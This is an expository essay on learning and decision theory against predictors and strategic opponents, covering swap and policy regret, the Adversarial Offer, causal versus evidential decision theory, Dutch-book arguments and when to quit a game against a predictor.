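Suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and she always picks the column with the highest total. The opponent plays Top for the first 500 rounds. She plays Left, and the totals reach 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. He then plays Bottom for the other 500. After 50 of these rounds, Left's total has dropped to 0, and she switches to Right. Middle is now her best reply, but its total is still −450 and doesn't reach Right's total of 0 until the last round. So she plays Right about 450 times, and he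 earns about 900. With a smaller bonus for Left and a longer match, his average approaches 1 a round.

Her external regret is zero because no single column would have earned more than her total of 0. She earned 50 from Left in the first phase and lost 50 in the second. The benchmark doesn't capture her mistake because Middle did terribly in the first phase and very well in the second.

### Swap regret

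Swap regret detects this mistake because it allows a different replacement for each move. It is the most the player could have gained from a rule such as "whenever I played Right, play Middle instead", again with the opponent's moves held fixed. She played Right only while he was playing Bottom, so the swap would have earned her 450.

Deng and colleagues proved that if the learner's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the opponent's average payoff cannot stay above the Stackelberg value. We can see why by grouping the rounds by the learner's move. In the rounds where she played Right, the opponent's moves average out to some mixture of Top and Bottom. If she has almost no swap regret, Right was nearly a best response to that mixture. He could therefore have got about the same payoff by announcing the mixture, and by definition no announcement earns more than the Stackelberg value. The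 same holds for her other moves.

With only two moves, every no-regret rule is also a no-swap-regret rule. External regret covers every swap except exchanging the two moves, and the gain from that exchange is the gain from always playing the first move plus the gain from always playing the second. A player with three or more moves needs a rule designed to limit swap regret. Over T rounds with N moves, the known bounds grow with √(T log N) for external regret and √(TN log N) for swap regret. With 100 moves, she therefore needs about 100 times as many rounds to get the same bound per round on swap regret as on external regret.

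She cannot get the protection without low swap regret. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, showed that if a rule can end up with a swap regret of R, there is a game in which an opponent earns, over the match, R/2 more than the Stackelberg value.

An opponent may also find it hard to work out the best way to exploit her. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a near-optimal sequence of moves against Hedge, and the shortfall can be a constant amount per round. Their proof encodes the travelling salesman problem with distances of 1 or 2 as a game against a Hedge learner. The result applies to the worst case in games where the number of available moves grows with the length of the match, and it rules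 out only near-optimal exploitation. The opponent in the game above, however, can work out by hand how to earn his 900.

### Giving away private information

The Stackelberg value assumes that the opponent knows the player's payoffs. If he doesn't know them, she can lose by letting him learn them. Okumura considers an advertiser who uses a learning rule to bid for space on a platform. Suppose the space is equally likely to be worth $2 or $3 to the advertiser, and the platform does not know which. A platform that had to set one permanent price would charge $2, since at $3 it would have only a 50% chance of selling the space. An advertiser with the higher value would then gain $1 a round.

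A platform that can change its price starts at $2.50. A no-regret learner with a value of $3 learns to buy and one with a value of $2 learns not to, so the platform soon knows which it faces. It then charges a cent less than the advertiser's value for the rest of the match. The learner keeps buying because a surplus of one cent is still better than none. Okumura proved that every no-regret rule allows this, including those with no swap regret. This is consistent with the result of Deng and colleagues, which caps the platform at its Stackelberg value, because once the platform knows the advertiser's value, that cap equals the advertiser's whole surplus.

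Okumura's remedy is a threat to leave, which works because the platform wants to go on trading. The advertiser first tries every option equally often, in an order that does not depend on the value of the space. It then settles on the best option and keeps comparing the results with those of the trial period. If they differ by more than chance would explain, it stops buying for good. The platform knows this rule in advance, so to keep the advertiser it would have to hold its prices steady before it had learned anything worth exploiting. In the long run, the advertiser does at least as well as it would under the fixed terms that are best for the platform, so an advertiser that values the space at $3 keeps at least $1 a round.

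### Policy regret

External and swap regret both hold the opponent's moves fixed, which makes little sense if he would have reacted to different play. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose again that cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and the other's cooperation raises it by 3, and that her opponent plays tit for tat. If she always defects, she earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Her external regret is zero, because always cooperating against the same sequence of moves would have earned her less. But if she had always cooperated, he would have too, and she would have earned 2,000 over 1,000 rounds.

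*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defined policy regret to make the second comparison. Policy regret is what the player would have earned by making the best fixed move every round, with the opponent reacting to it, minus what she did earn. For the constant defector it is 1,997. Hedge also learns to defect here, because defecting earns exactly 1 more in every round when the opponent's moves are held fixed.

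The two kinds of regret can conflict. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a rule with no policy regret must also have no external regret. Against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates has no policy regret, but her external regret is 1 per round, because defecting would have earned her that much more if her opponent had still cooperated every time.

No rule can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent who punishes a particular first move forever. If the player makes that move with probability p, she loses on average p more per round than she would have with a different first move, and nothing she learns later can undo it. In another of their examples, the opponent runs a copy of EXP3's calculations and sets each option's loss equal to its current probability. EXP3 drifts towards equal probabilities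 and, with two options, loses about one half per round. If the player had chosen the same option every round, the copy would have moved probability away from that option, and her average loss would have shrunk to zero.

She can do better if the opponent's memory is limited to the last m rounds. Arora and colleagues have an ordinary no-regret rule repeat each chosen move for a block of rounds and learn only from the block's average payoff. With blocks of ten against tit for tat, cooperating averages 1.7 or 2, depending on the previous block, and defecting averages 0.3 or 0, so the rule learns to cooperate. It learns more slowly because each block gives it only one observation. For EXP3, the bound on regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

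### The repeated Adversarial Offer

In the Adversarial Offer, each of two boxes costs $1, and the seller has put $3 in each box that she predicts the buyer will not buy. The buyer may buy one box or neither. If they repeat this every day and the seller's predictions are perfect, a buyer who alternates between the boxes always gets an empty one and loses $1 a day.

The buyer then looks back and sees that box 1 was empty on the days he bought it and held $3 on the others. If the seller's predictions had stayed the same, always buying box 1 would have lost him $1 half the time and gained him $2 half the time, an average gain of $0.50. But the seller would have predicted that plan and left box 1 empty.

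| Buyer's rule | Average payoff with past predictions held fixed | Average payoff when the seller predicts the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate between boxes | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Always buy box 1 | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Always buy box 2 | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Buy nothing | $0.00 | $0.00 |

His external regret of $1.50 a round suggests buying the same box every time, but the remedy for his policy regret of $1 a round is to stop buying.

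A learning rule's behaviour here depends on which payoffs it counts. Suppose the buyer uses Hedge and sees the contents of both boxes every day. Whenever he buys, the total payoff recorded for the chosen box falls by 1 and the total for the other rises by 2. If he buys nothing, both rise by 2. Both totals therefore grow, while the total for buying nothing stays at 0. With the usual learning rate for 1,000 rounds, he has only about a 5% chance of declining to buy after 100 rounds, and he loses about $980 over the match.

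Suppose he uses EXP3 and sees only his own payoffs. EXP3 divides each payoff by the probability of the option that produced it, to make up for the rounds in which it did not try that option. Because the seller predicts him perfectly, every box he buys is empty. He sees the same payoffs as he would if both boxes were always empty, so the ordinary regret bound applies. With payoffs between −$1 and $2, the version of the bound that Arora and colleagues cite limits his expected loss to at most about $456 in 1,000 rounds and $1,440 in 10,000. His average loss per round shrinks towards zero as he learns to decline.

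The buyer who uses Hedge does worse than the other buyer despite having more information, because Hedge wrongly counts the $3 in the box he left as money he could have had.

### Learners who face a predictor

Many reinforcement learning programs resemble the second buyer. They estimate the value of each action from the payoffs they have received for it, and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied such learners in settings where payoffs may depend directly on the learner's policy, which is the probability it gives to each action.

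They found that these learners can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses is a best choice when the environment responds to that policy. Suppose the seller in the Adversarial Offer knows the buyer's probabilities but cannot foresee his draw, so she predicts his choice with a separate draw from the same probabilities. If he buys box 1 with probability a, the box is empty with probability a, and buying it earns him 3(1 − a) − 1 = 2 − 3a on average. The only ratifiable policy is to buy each box half the time, which earns $0.50 a round.

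He could earn $0.67 on average by buying each box a third of the time and buying nothing the rest of the time. But under that policy, each purchase earns $1 on average, while declining earns nothing. A learner who noticed this would stop declining, and the seller's predictions would change with the learner's policy. Similarly, a learner in Newcomb's problem ends up taking both boxes if the predictor works this way, because at any given policy, taking both earns $1,000 more on average.

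Bell and colleagues showed that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that in some cases a learner normally cannot converge to it and so never settles on any policy. This can happen to a buyer who nearly always chooses the option with the highest estimated value. Once he favours box 1, the seller predicts this and he loses money until his estimate for that box drops. The same then happens with box 2. When both estimates fall below zero, he mostly declines, so the seller usually fills both boxes. An occasional trial purchase then makes money, and he starts buying again.

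*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives these results as a reason to evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. Its agent, built for simple bandit and Newcomb-like problems, picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected payoff, given its uncertainty. The agent is a small working version of an answer to Kosoy's question about how to act when no hypothesis describes the environment exactly.

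*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard for agents who face a long series of decisions and cannot compute everything relevant to them, including what a predictor of their choices will do. Such an agent estimates the payoff of each choice it makes, and in the long run its estimates must not exceed its actual payoffs on average. The agent must also test hypotheses, which recommend options and predict their payoffs. If a hypothesis that the agent could compute efficiently keeps predicting higher payoffs than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it, and may reject it only if the recommended options yield less than predicted.

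In the repeated Adversarial Offer with a perfect seller, one hypothesis might be that the buyer should choose box 1 and will gain $0.50, the figure he found by looking back. He loses $1 each time he tests it. He can test it less often as the series goes on, so the average loss per round from testing can shrink to zero while he declines in almost all the other rounds.

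## Causal and evidential reasoning about one's own predictability

A player in the prediction game can judge a round by how often the prediction matches her word, or by her belief about the prediction alone. These methods use different definitions of expected utility, and philosophers have disagreed for about half a century over which a rational agent should maximise.

### Two definitions of expected utility

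Both definitions divide the possible situations into states, such as "the prediction is 'zero'" and "the prediction is 'one'", and average an act's payoff over them. They differ only in the weights. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, writes the evidential version as

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) u(a, s)

and the causal version as

U(a) = Σ P(s) u(a, s),

where a is an act, s is a state that the act does not affect, and u(a, s) is the payoff of the act in that state. V weights each state by its probability given that the agent performs the act, so the act counts as evidence about the state. U uses the same weights for every act. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should maximise V, and CDT is the view that she should maximise U.

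Lu illustrates the difference with an umbrella. Rain is more likely on days when people carry umbrellas, but carrying one does not make it rain.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. V is $990,000 for taking only the closed box and $11,000 for taking both, so a follower of EDT takes one box. If c is the probability that the million is in the closed box, U is $1,000,000c for taking only that box and $1,000,000c + $1,000 for taking both. A follower of CDT therefore takes both boxes, whatever the value of c.

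### Why a causal reasoner never leaves

In the prediction game, the causal reasoner's choice of word does depend on her probabilities. If she thinks the prediction is "zero" with probability p, saying "one" is worth 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 and saying "zero" is worth 3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p. These add up to 2, so one of them is always worth at least 1. Leaving is worth 0, so she never leaves. The fictitious player had this problem with beliefs based on her counts, but Armstrong's argument covers any belief about the prediction, however she formed it.

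From her record of losses, a causal reasoner may come to believe that Omega will match her next word with a probability of 0.99. Armstrong's conclusion that she can learn that Omega predicts other people well, but never that it predicts her well, is therefore slightly too strong. However, her belief doesn't affect her calculation of U, because it is about how her word and the prediction are correlated, and the formula uses only p. A follower of EDT does use this belief, and leaves once she puts Omega's accuracy above the break-even point of 3/4.

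### The Adversarial Offer

The Adversarial Offer illustrates the same point with a single choice, so slow learning cannot explain the buyer's failure. As before, each of the two boxes costs $1, and the seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. She and the buyer both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

In the evidential calculation, any box the buyer buys contains money only if the predictor was wrong, so the expected value of buying is V = 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

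For the causal calculation, let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that she predicted box 1 and box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy nothing. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these probabilities sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more. Buying that box has an expected payoff of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. The table gives an example with p₀ = 0.2, p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.3.

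| Option | Causal value (U) | Evidential value (V) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | +$0.50 | −$0.25 |
| Buy box 2 | +$1.10 | −$0.25 |
| Buy nothing | $0.00 | $0.00 |

The buyer therefore chooses box 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that he agrees with the seller as soon as he has paid. He then treats his choice as evidence, thinks his box has only a 25% chance of containing $3, and wishes he had bought the other one. He could have foreseen this regret, which he would also have felt if he had bought box 1.

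### Paying to avoid one's own later choice

In an extended version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

He knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. On Monday he is only forecasting that purchase, so he uses the same conditional probabilities as an onlooker would. He expects the purchase to cost him $0.25, so he pays the $0.20 to avoid it.

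He could keep all his money by turning down Monday's offer and buying nothing on Tuesday, so the $0.20 fee only protects him from his own later choice. Even a follower of EDT would pay it on Monday if he knew he would be following CDT by Tuesday.

The same thing could happen in the prediction game. Against a predictor with an accuracy of 0.9, a player who never leaves loses nine rounds on average before she wins one, for a total of 3 − 9 = −6. If she knows this about herself, it makes sense for her to pay up to 6 beforehand to someone who will keep her from playing, even though she could leave in the first round for free.

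The buyer who pays on Monday is certain to lose money, so Oesterheld and Conitzer call the arrangement a Dutch book, a set of offers that an agent accepts one at a time although together they guarantee a loss. The seller seems to know more than the agent, which a bookmaker in such an argument is not supposed to do. They reply that a third party could make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to a seller who never looks inside.

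A causal theorist may object that agents often have good reason to see a choice differently at different times. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT would pay to commit herself to one box before the predictor examines her, but would take both afterwards. If both boxes are transparent, a follower of EDT would likewise pay to commit herself to one box before she looks, but would take both once she sees the million. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that these changes are defensible, because the predictor examines the agent in the first case and the agent looks at the boxes in the second. But nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday, and the buyer learns nothing about the boxes.

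The simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem also counts against paying the fee. It relies on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off, which the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz states in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices. The buyer who pays $0.20 knows that refusing both offers would leave him $0.20 better off.

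### Unpredictable buyers and coin tosses

The simplest defence of CDT is that its followers might be unpredictable, but they would have to be completely so, because the seller can profit from even a slight edge. Suppose she is right only 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in each box instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least 0.5 × $2.10 − $1 = $0.05 from at least one of the boxes, but on average he loses $1 − 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.055. A causal theorist could say that anyone so predictable is not really following CDT. But then a deterministic program could never follow CDT if the seller had its code, which Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

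Choosing by coin toss would make the buyer unpredictable, but causal decision theory gives him no positive reason to do so, because by its reasoning a toss can't be worth more than choosing the better box.

Ahmed turned this into a separate objection by adding a coin to Death in Damascus, an older case by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. In the original, a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that they have an appointment the next day. Death wrote down the place weeks ago and is extremely good at predicting where people will be. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. The more he leans towards one city, the more likely it seems that Death will be there, and the better the other city looks. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer wavers between boxes for the same reason. But the man in Damascus can expect to die either way, so CDT leaves him no worse off, whereas the buyer could have refused the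 offer.

In Ahmed's version, a merchant offers the man, for a small fee, the toss of a coin that Death cannot foresee. Lu calculates the causal value of each option, giving survival a value of 10. The values of the two cities add up to 10, so one of them is worth at least 5, while the toss is worth 5 minus the fee. A follower of CDT therefore never pays for the toss, even though it would raise his chance of survival from almost nothing to one half. Lu defends CDT by arguing that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death can foresee every decision but not a coin, and that the case for paying looks weaker once we consider possible explanations. The explanation is simple when the player is a program, because a seller who has its source code can predict its decisions but not a physical source of noise attached to the computer.

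CDT allows the buyer to toss a coin if the two boxes look equally good to him. He then gains $0.50 on average if the seller cannot foresee the result. Leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss may fail, because a buyer who suspects that they are empty will buy nothing, even by causal reasoning. The seller does better to watch him and remove the money if she sees him toss. Tossing then causes the boxes to be empty, so a causal reasoner avoids it, picks a box deliberately and loses $0.25 on average as before. If she cannot watch him, she can raise the amounts in the boxes until buying looks worthwhile despite his suspicion.

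### Ratifiable choices

Some causal theorists require choices, like the learners' policies discussed earlier, to be ratifiable. A single choice is ratifiable if it is still the best one, by causal reasoning, given what the agent would believe on learning that he had made it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable.

In the Adversarial Offer, this requirement rules out buying either box, because a buyer who knows he will buy one would rather have the other. It also rules out refusing, because a buyer who knows he will refuse infers that the seller probably predicted this and filled both boxes. Each box then has at least a 75% chance of containing $3, so buying one has an expected profit of at least $1.25. As in the repeated offer, tossing a coin to choose a box is ratifiable if the seller cannot predict how the coin will land. But if she leaves both boxes empty when she predicts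 a toss, tossing is not ratifiable either, because a buyer who knew he would toss would rather keep his dollar.

Other causal theorists, including James Joyce, treat deliberation as a process that has to settle before the agent acts. As Solomon (2025) describes it in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, the agent calculates the causal value of each option, becomes more confident that he will take the best one, updates his beliefs about the prediction, and repeats this until nothing changes. In Death in Damascus, he ends up thinking he is equally likely to choose either city and is indifferent between them. In the Adversarial Offer, he ends up thinking he is equally likely to choose either box, and both still look at least $0.50 better than refusing, so he still takes a box at an expected loss, although his reasoning is now consistent.

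### Staying undecided

Schwarz thinks the buyer should remain undecided. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, he objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer evaluate the options by the probabilities the buyer held before he started deliberating. In the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, the buyer should choose an option only if it has the highest expected utility at the moment of choice. Neither box meets this condition, and neither does refusing.

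The buyer will still end up doing something. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, distinguishes choosing an act, which involves forming an intention, from merely performing it. Some process below the level of reasoning may determine which box the buyer takes, in which case he takes it without having chosen it.

If the seller cannot foresee how this process will turn out, the buyer's indecision has the same effect as a coin toss. If he is equally likely to end up with either box, the one he buys is full about half the time, so he gains about $0.50 on average. He has no reason to pay the $0.20 on Monday, and he does better than a follower of EDT, who gains nothing.

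If the seller can foresee it, neither a choice nor a state of indecision is stable. Schwarz then finds it intuitive that buying nothing is better than buying a box, but he does not derive this from the causal formula. He also considers the possibility that rationality neither permits nor forbids anything here. A buyer who knew he was inclined to buy a box would then be right to pay the $0.20, but CDT would not have recommended buying the box.

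This is a fair answer to the charge that CDT recommends a sure loss, but it gives little guidance to someone who has to act. That lack of guidance matters most in the prediction game, where the player can't profit from indecision against Omega and the theory does not recommend leaving.

Schwarz finds a case by Dmitri Gallow more troubling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she expects him to end up with, $100 in the next box and a bill for $100 in the remaining one. If he expects to keep his box, he thinks it is empty and the next one holds $100. If he expects to swap, he thinks his box holds the bill and the next one is empty. By causal reasoning, swapping leaves him $40 better off in both cases, even after the fee. Yet if the predictor is never wrong, agents who swap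 always end up with an empty box and lose $60, while agents who keep their first box lose nothing.

The agent has made up his mind about swapping, so staying undecided can't help him at that stage. Schwarz compares the case to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor gives followers of CDT worse boxes than she gives followers of EDT. That explains the loss, but whoever collects the $60 still has a reason to seek out followers of CDT.

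### The Frustrater

Jack Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* describes a case he devised with Ian Wells. The agent can take either a safe envelope containing $40 or one of two closed boxes containing $100 between them. If a reliable predictor called the Frustrater predicted that she would take one box, all $100 is in the other. If it predicted that she would take the envelope, each box contains $50. The causal values of the boxes add up to $100, so at least one box is always worth $50 or more, which is better than the envelope's $40. A follower of CDT therefore takes a box and usually gets nothing.

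Spencer then lets the agent choose beforehand between a room where she gets $35 and a room where she faces the Frustrater. A follower of CDT knows that she would probably pick an empty box in the second room, so she takes the $35, although she could have taken the $40 in the second room. Her reasoning is like that of the buyer who pays on Monday. Spencer argues that a perfectly rational agent would never take the $35, because she never needs protection from her own choices. Under what he calls the Guaranteed Principle, a rational agent prefers a decision in which some option is sure to pay a given amount to one in which every option pays less.

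Spencer's argument does not depend on the fact that others can exploit followers of CDT. In Ahmed's Insurance, a follower of CDT may choose a sequence that is sure to lose $15 when another would have been sure to gain $25. Spencer thinks that both of her choices are rational, and that her earlier and later selves are in a prisoner's dilemma because their evidence leads them to value the outcomes differently. There is no such conflict in the two-room case. If she thinks the boxes are equally likely to hold the $100, both selves value entering the second room and taking a box at $50, yet she still takes the $35.

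Solomon replies that a causal reasoner can take the envelope if she is averse to risk. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which an agent gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For example, she might square that chance, so that a probability of one half counts as a quarter. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and a 25% chance that it predicted each box. Each box is then worth 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = $31.25 to her, which is less than the $40 in the envelope. She would also prefer the second room to the $35. Causal theorists who regard such risk aversion as irrational can use it to explain away the intuition in favour of the envelope.

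Solomon does not apply this risk aversion to the Adversarial Offer, where it protects the buyer only if the prize is small enough. A buyer who squares probabilities values a box with an even chance of containing $3 at −$1 + 3 × 0.25 = −$0.25, and refuses. But if the seller is right 90% of the time, she can afford to put $9 in each box. At least one box is then worth −$1 + 9 × 0.25 = +$1.25 or more to him, although he loses 10 cents on average by buying. His risk aversion does not depend on the seller's accuracy, so she can overcome it by raising the prize.

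### Betting against a causal reasoner

In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Abram Demski uses side bets to extract money from the agent, so the predictor doesn't have to profit from the agent's choice. Suppose the man in Death in Damascus can, as part of his decision, buy a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if he survives. Reasoning causally, he gives himself a 50% chance of surviving, so the bet is worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 to him and he takes it. Once he has acted, he treats his choice as evidence and thinks he will almost certainly die. The bookmaker then offers him 0.5 to give up his claim to the 3. He accepts, and has lost 0.5 whether he lives or dies.

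He knew all along that he would sell the bet back. But the bookmaker makes the second offer whether or not he buys the bet, and he can't stop himself from accepting it, so buying still looks worth 0.5 to him.

Demski aims to extend this to any act for which the causal and evidential expectations differ, provided the agent assigns some probability to performing it. The possible loss shrinks as the act becomes less likely. A critic pointed out that adding a bet can change which act is best, and Demski suggested making the bets very small to avoid this. He concludes that the two expectations should be equal, but he does not take this to mean that causes are irrelevant. He thinks a satisfactory causal theory should account for physical connections and also logical ones, such as the connection between an agent's reasoning and an accurate model of it.

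### How other theories reach refusal

A follower of EDT refuses the Adversarial Offer because buying has an expected value of −$0.25, which is less than the $0 he gets by refusing. To calculate this, he needs to know how accurate the seller's predictions are, but not how she makes them.

The standard objection to EDT is that it confuses evidence with control. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a brain lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smokers then get cancer more often than non-smokers, so smoking seems to have a lower V than abstaining, although giving it up would not protect anyone. Defenders of EDT reply that someone who already feels the desire learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking.

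Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* mentions a different challenge, from philosophers who think a deliberating agent should regard her acts as evidentially independent of the past. If they are right, P(s | a) equals P(s), so V equals U and a follower of EDT should also buy a box. In the prediction game, however, the player would have to set aside a long record of correct predictions when it would help her choose.

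Functional decision theory (FDT), proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats a decision as the output of a procedure. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent has in effect already run that procedure. Under FDT, the agent therefore chooses the output that would have the best results, counting its effect on the prediction as well as on the agent's own act. If the buyer's procedure outputs "buy box 1", the seller's model of it probably gave the same output yesterday, and she left box 1 empty. Buying has an expected value of −$0.25, so he refuses.

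FDT and EDT can disagree if the seller's prediction does not depend on the buyer's reasoning. Suppose she predicts from his date of birth, which happens to correlate with the box that people buy. FDT then holds her prediction fixed, as CDT does, so a buyer who follows FDT buys a box. He would lose money on average, unless he could already tell from his date of birth which box she had left empty.

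Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, thinks that theories of this kind run into trouble when an agent knows that a normally reliable predictor has made a mistake. In a well-known example, an agent must choose between two open boxes. The left box is free and the right one costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left box if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. The agent can see the bomb. FDT still tells the agent to take the left box and die, because agents whose decision procedure picks the left box almost always save $100 and find no bomb. Critics think this is plainly wrong for someone who can see the bomb. Defenders reply that an agent who follows FDT will almost never see one.

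### Can a suitable setup penalise any theory?

A causal theorist may object that these cases only show that predictors can put followers of CDT at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that no theory can do best in every situation, since someone could always offer a prize for using a different one. But an agent who misses such a prize loses none of the money she already has. They claim that there is no equally general way to make an agent lose money when she could keep it all by refusing to play.

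Weatherson describes a game in which evidential decision theory does worse than Gallow's version of causal decision theory, even though the game offers no prize for following a particular theory. The player sees the result of a fair coin toss and publicly says "up" or "down". A demon that has predicted her strategy then guesses how the coin landed.

| Coin | Player says | Her payoff if the demon guesses heads | Her payoff if it guesses tails |
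|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends "up". After tails, a follower of EDT compares her expected payoffs, assuming the demon has foreseen her choice. If it expected "up" whatever the coin showed, it has to guess at random, and she gets 34 on average. If it expected "down" after tails, it guesses correctly and she gets 44, so she says "down". But then "up" reveals heads to the demon, so she never wins the 400 and averages 42. Gallow's theory recommends "up" after tails as well, so the demon learns nothing from her word and she averages 127.

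Followers of EDT may also pay to restrict their own later choices, as in a two-step game that Wells describes. Ahmed objects that the comparison with CDT is unfair, because followers of the two theories have different evidence about what they will do later. Weatherson answers that they also have different evidence in Newcomb's problem, where Ahmed thinks the comparison is fair.

The $0.20 fee is therefore weaker evidence against CDT than it first appears, since EDT can also lead an agent to pay to restrict her own later choices. It is harder to find a counterpart to the original Adversarial Offer, in which a follower of EDT would lose money on average through a single choice. She buys only if her expected payoff, given that she buys, is at least the 0 she can get by refusing, so she will not lose money on average in such a choice if she has the seller's accuracy right.

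## When to leave a game against a predictor

A player who follows EDT in the prediction game needs to know how accurate the predictor must be for leaving to be better than playing. If she doesn't know its accuracy, she also has to decide how many rounds she is willing to lose while she finds out.

### The break-even accuracy

Suppose the prediction matches the player's word with probability q in every round, whichever word she says, and she plays until she wins. Let V be her expected total. With probability 1 − q she gains 3 and the game ends. With probability q she loses 1 and is back where she started, with V still to come. So

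V = 3(1 − q) + q(V − 1),

which simplifies to

V = 3 − q/(1 − q).

The 3 is the prize she eventually wins, and q/(1 − q) is the average number of rounds she loses first.

| Accuracy q | Average losses before the win | Value of one round | Value of playing until a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +1 | +2 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | +0.6 | +1.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −0.6 | −6 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −0.96 | −96 |

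If she tosses a coin whose result the predictor cannot foresee, q is 0.5 and the game is worth 2. She should leave if the predictor's accuracy is above 75%. With a prize of g and a loss of l, the break-even accuracy is g/(g + l), so a prize of 9 would make the game worth playing against any predictor who is right less than 90% of the time.

The last two columns always have the same sign, because V is the value of one round multiplied by the average number of rounds. A player who knows q should therefore either leave before the first round or stay until she wins. Her past losses should not affect this choice. If q is 0.6 and she has lost ten rounds, she can no longer finish ahead, but another round is still worth 0.6.

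If she is wrong about q, she gives up at most 3 by leaving a game she should have played, but she can lose any amount by staying in a game she should have left.

### Leaving when the accuracy is unknown

Suppose the player knows only that her opponent either foresees every choice or guesses at random. Let r be her probability that he foresees every choice. The next prediction then matches her word with probability r + (1 − r)/2, and the expected payoff of one more round is

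3(1 − r)/2 − (1 + r)/2 = 1 − 2r.

This is positive as long as r is below one half. A perfect predictor always matches her and a guesser matches her half the time, so each loss doubles the odds that she faces a perfect predictor. If r starts at 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 128 to 99 after seven losses, so she leaves. If r starts at 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and reach 16 to 9 after four losses, so she leaves then.

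Looking further ahead would not change this rule. A win ends the game, so she faces another round only after a loss, and each loss raises r. Once the next round is not worth playing, no later round will be either. The argument applies whatever accuracies she considers possible, provided the true accuracy stays constant.

The rule does her little harm if her opponent is a guesser. With a 1% prior, she leaves a guesser before her first win in only one game in 128. Her expected total, allowing for both kinds of opponent, is about 1.89 with a 1% prior and about 1.29 with a 10% prior. If the skilled opponent is right 90% of the time instead of always, each loss multiplies the odds by only 1.8, and she leaves once r reaches 62.5%. That takes nine losses with a 1% prior and five with a 10% prior.

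These figures all assume that, when deciding whether to speak, the player may use the probability that the prediction will match the word she chooses. A causal reasoner rejects this assumption, so she can make the same updates and still never leave.

One reader of Armstrong's post replied that a causal reasoner could suspect Omega of cheating by changing its prediction after she speaks. Her word would then cause the match, and she could leave for causal reasons. This works only if she finds cheating likely enough compared with honest foresight. Suppose she first assigns a 1% probability to cheating, 3% to foresight and the rest to guessing. Every loss supports cheating and foresight equally, so the probability of cheating never rises above 25%. The better word is then worth at least 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.5 to her, so she keeps playing.

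### A predictor who chooses the bets

Kosoy's argument against relying on a single prior extends this problem from one small game to betting in general. Suppose someone offers a Bayesian player an even bet of $1 on a yes-no question and lets her choose the side. If she thinks the answer is yes with probability p, she expects to win 2p − 1 dollars by betting on yes and 1 − 2p dollars by betting on no. At least one of these is zero or more, so she can always find an acceptable side. But if Omega, which knows more than she does and can predict her, offers only bets on which she will choose the wrong side, she loses for as long as the offers continue. Kosoy accepts that the player may know, in some sense, that Omega is cheating her, but argues that nothing within Bayesianism justifies turning the bets down.

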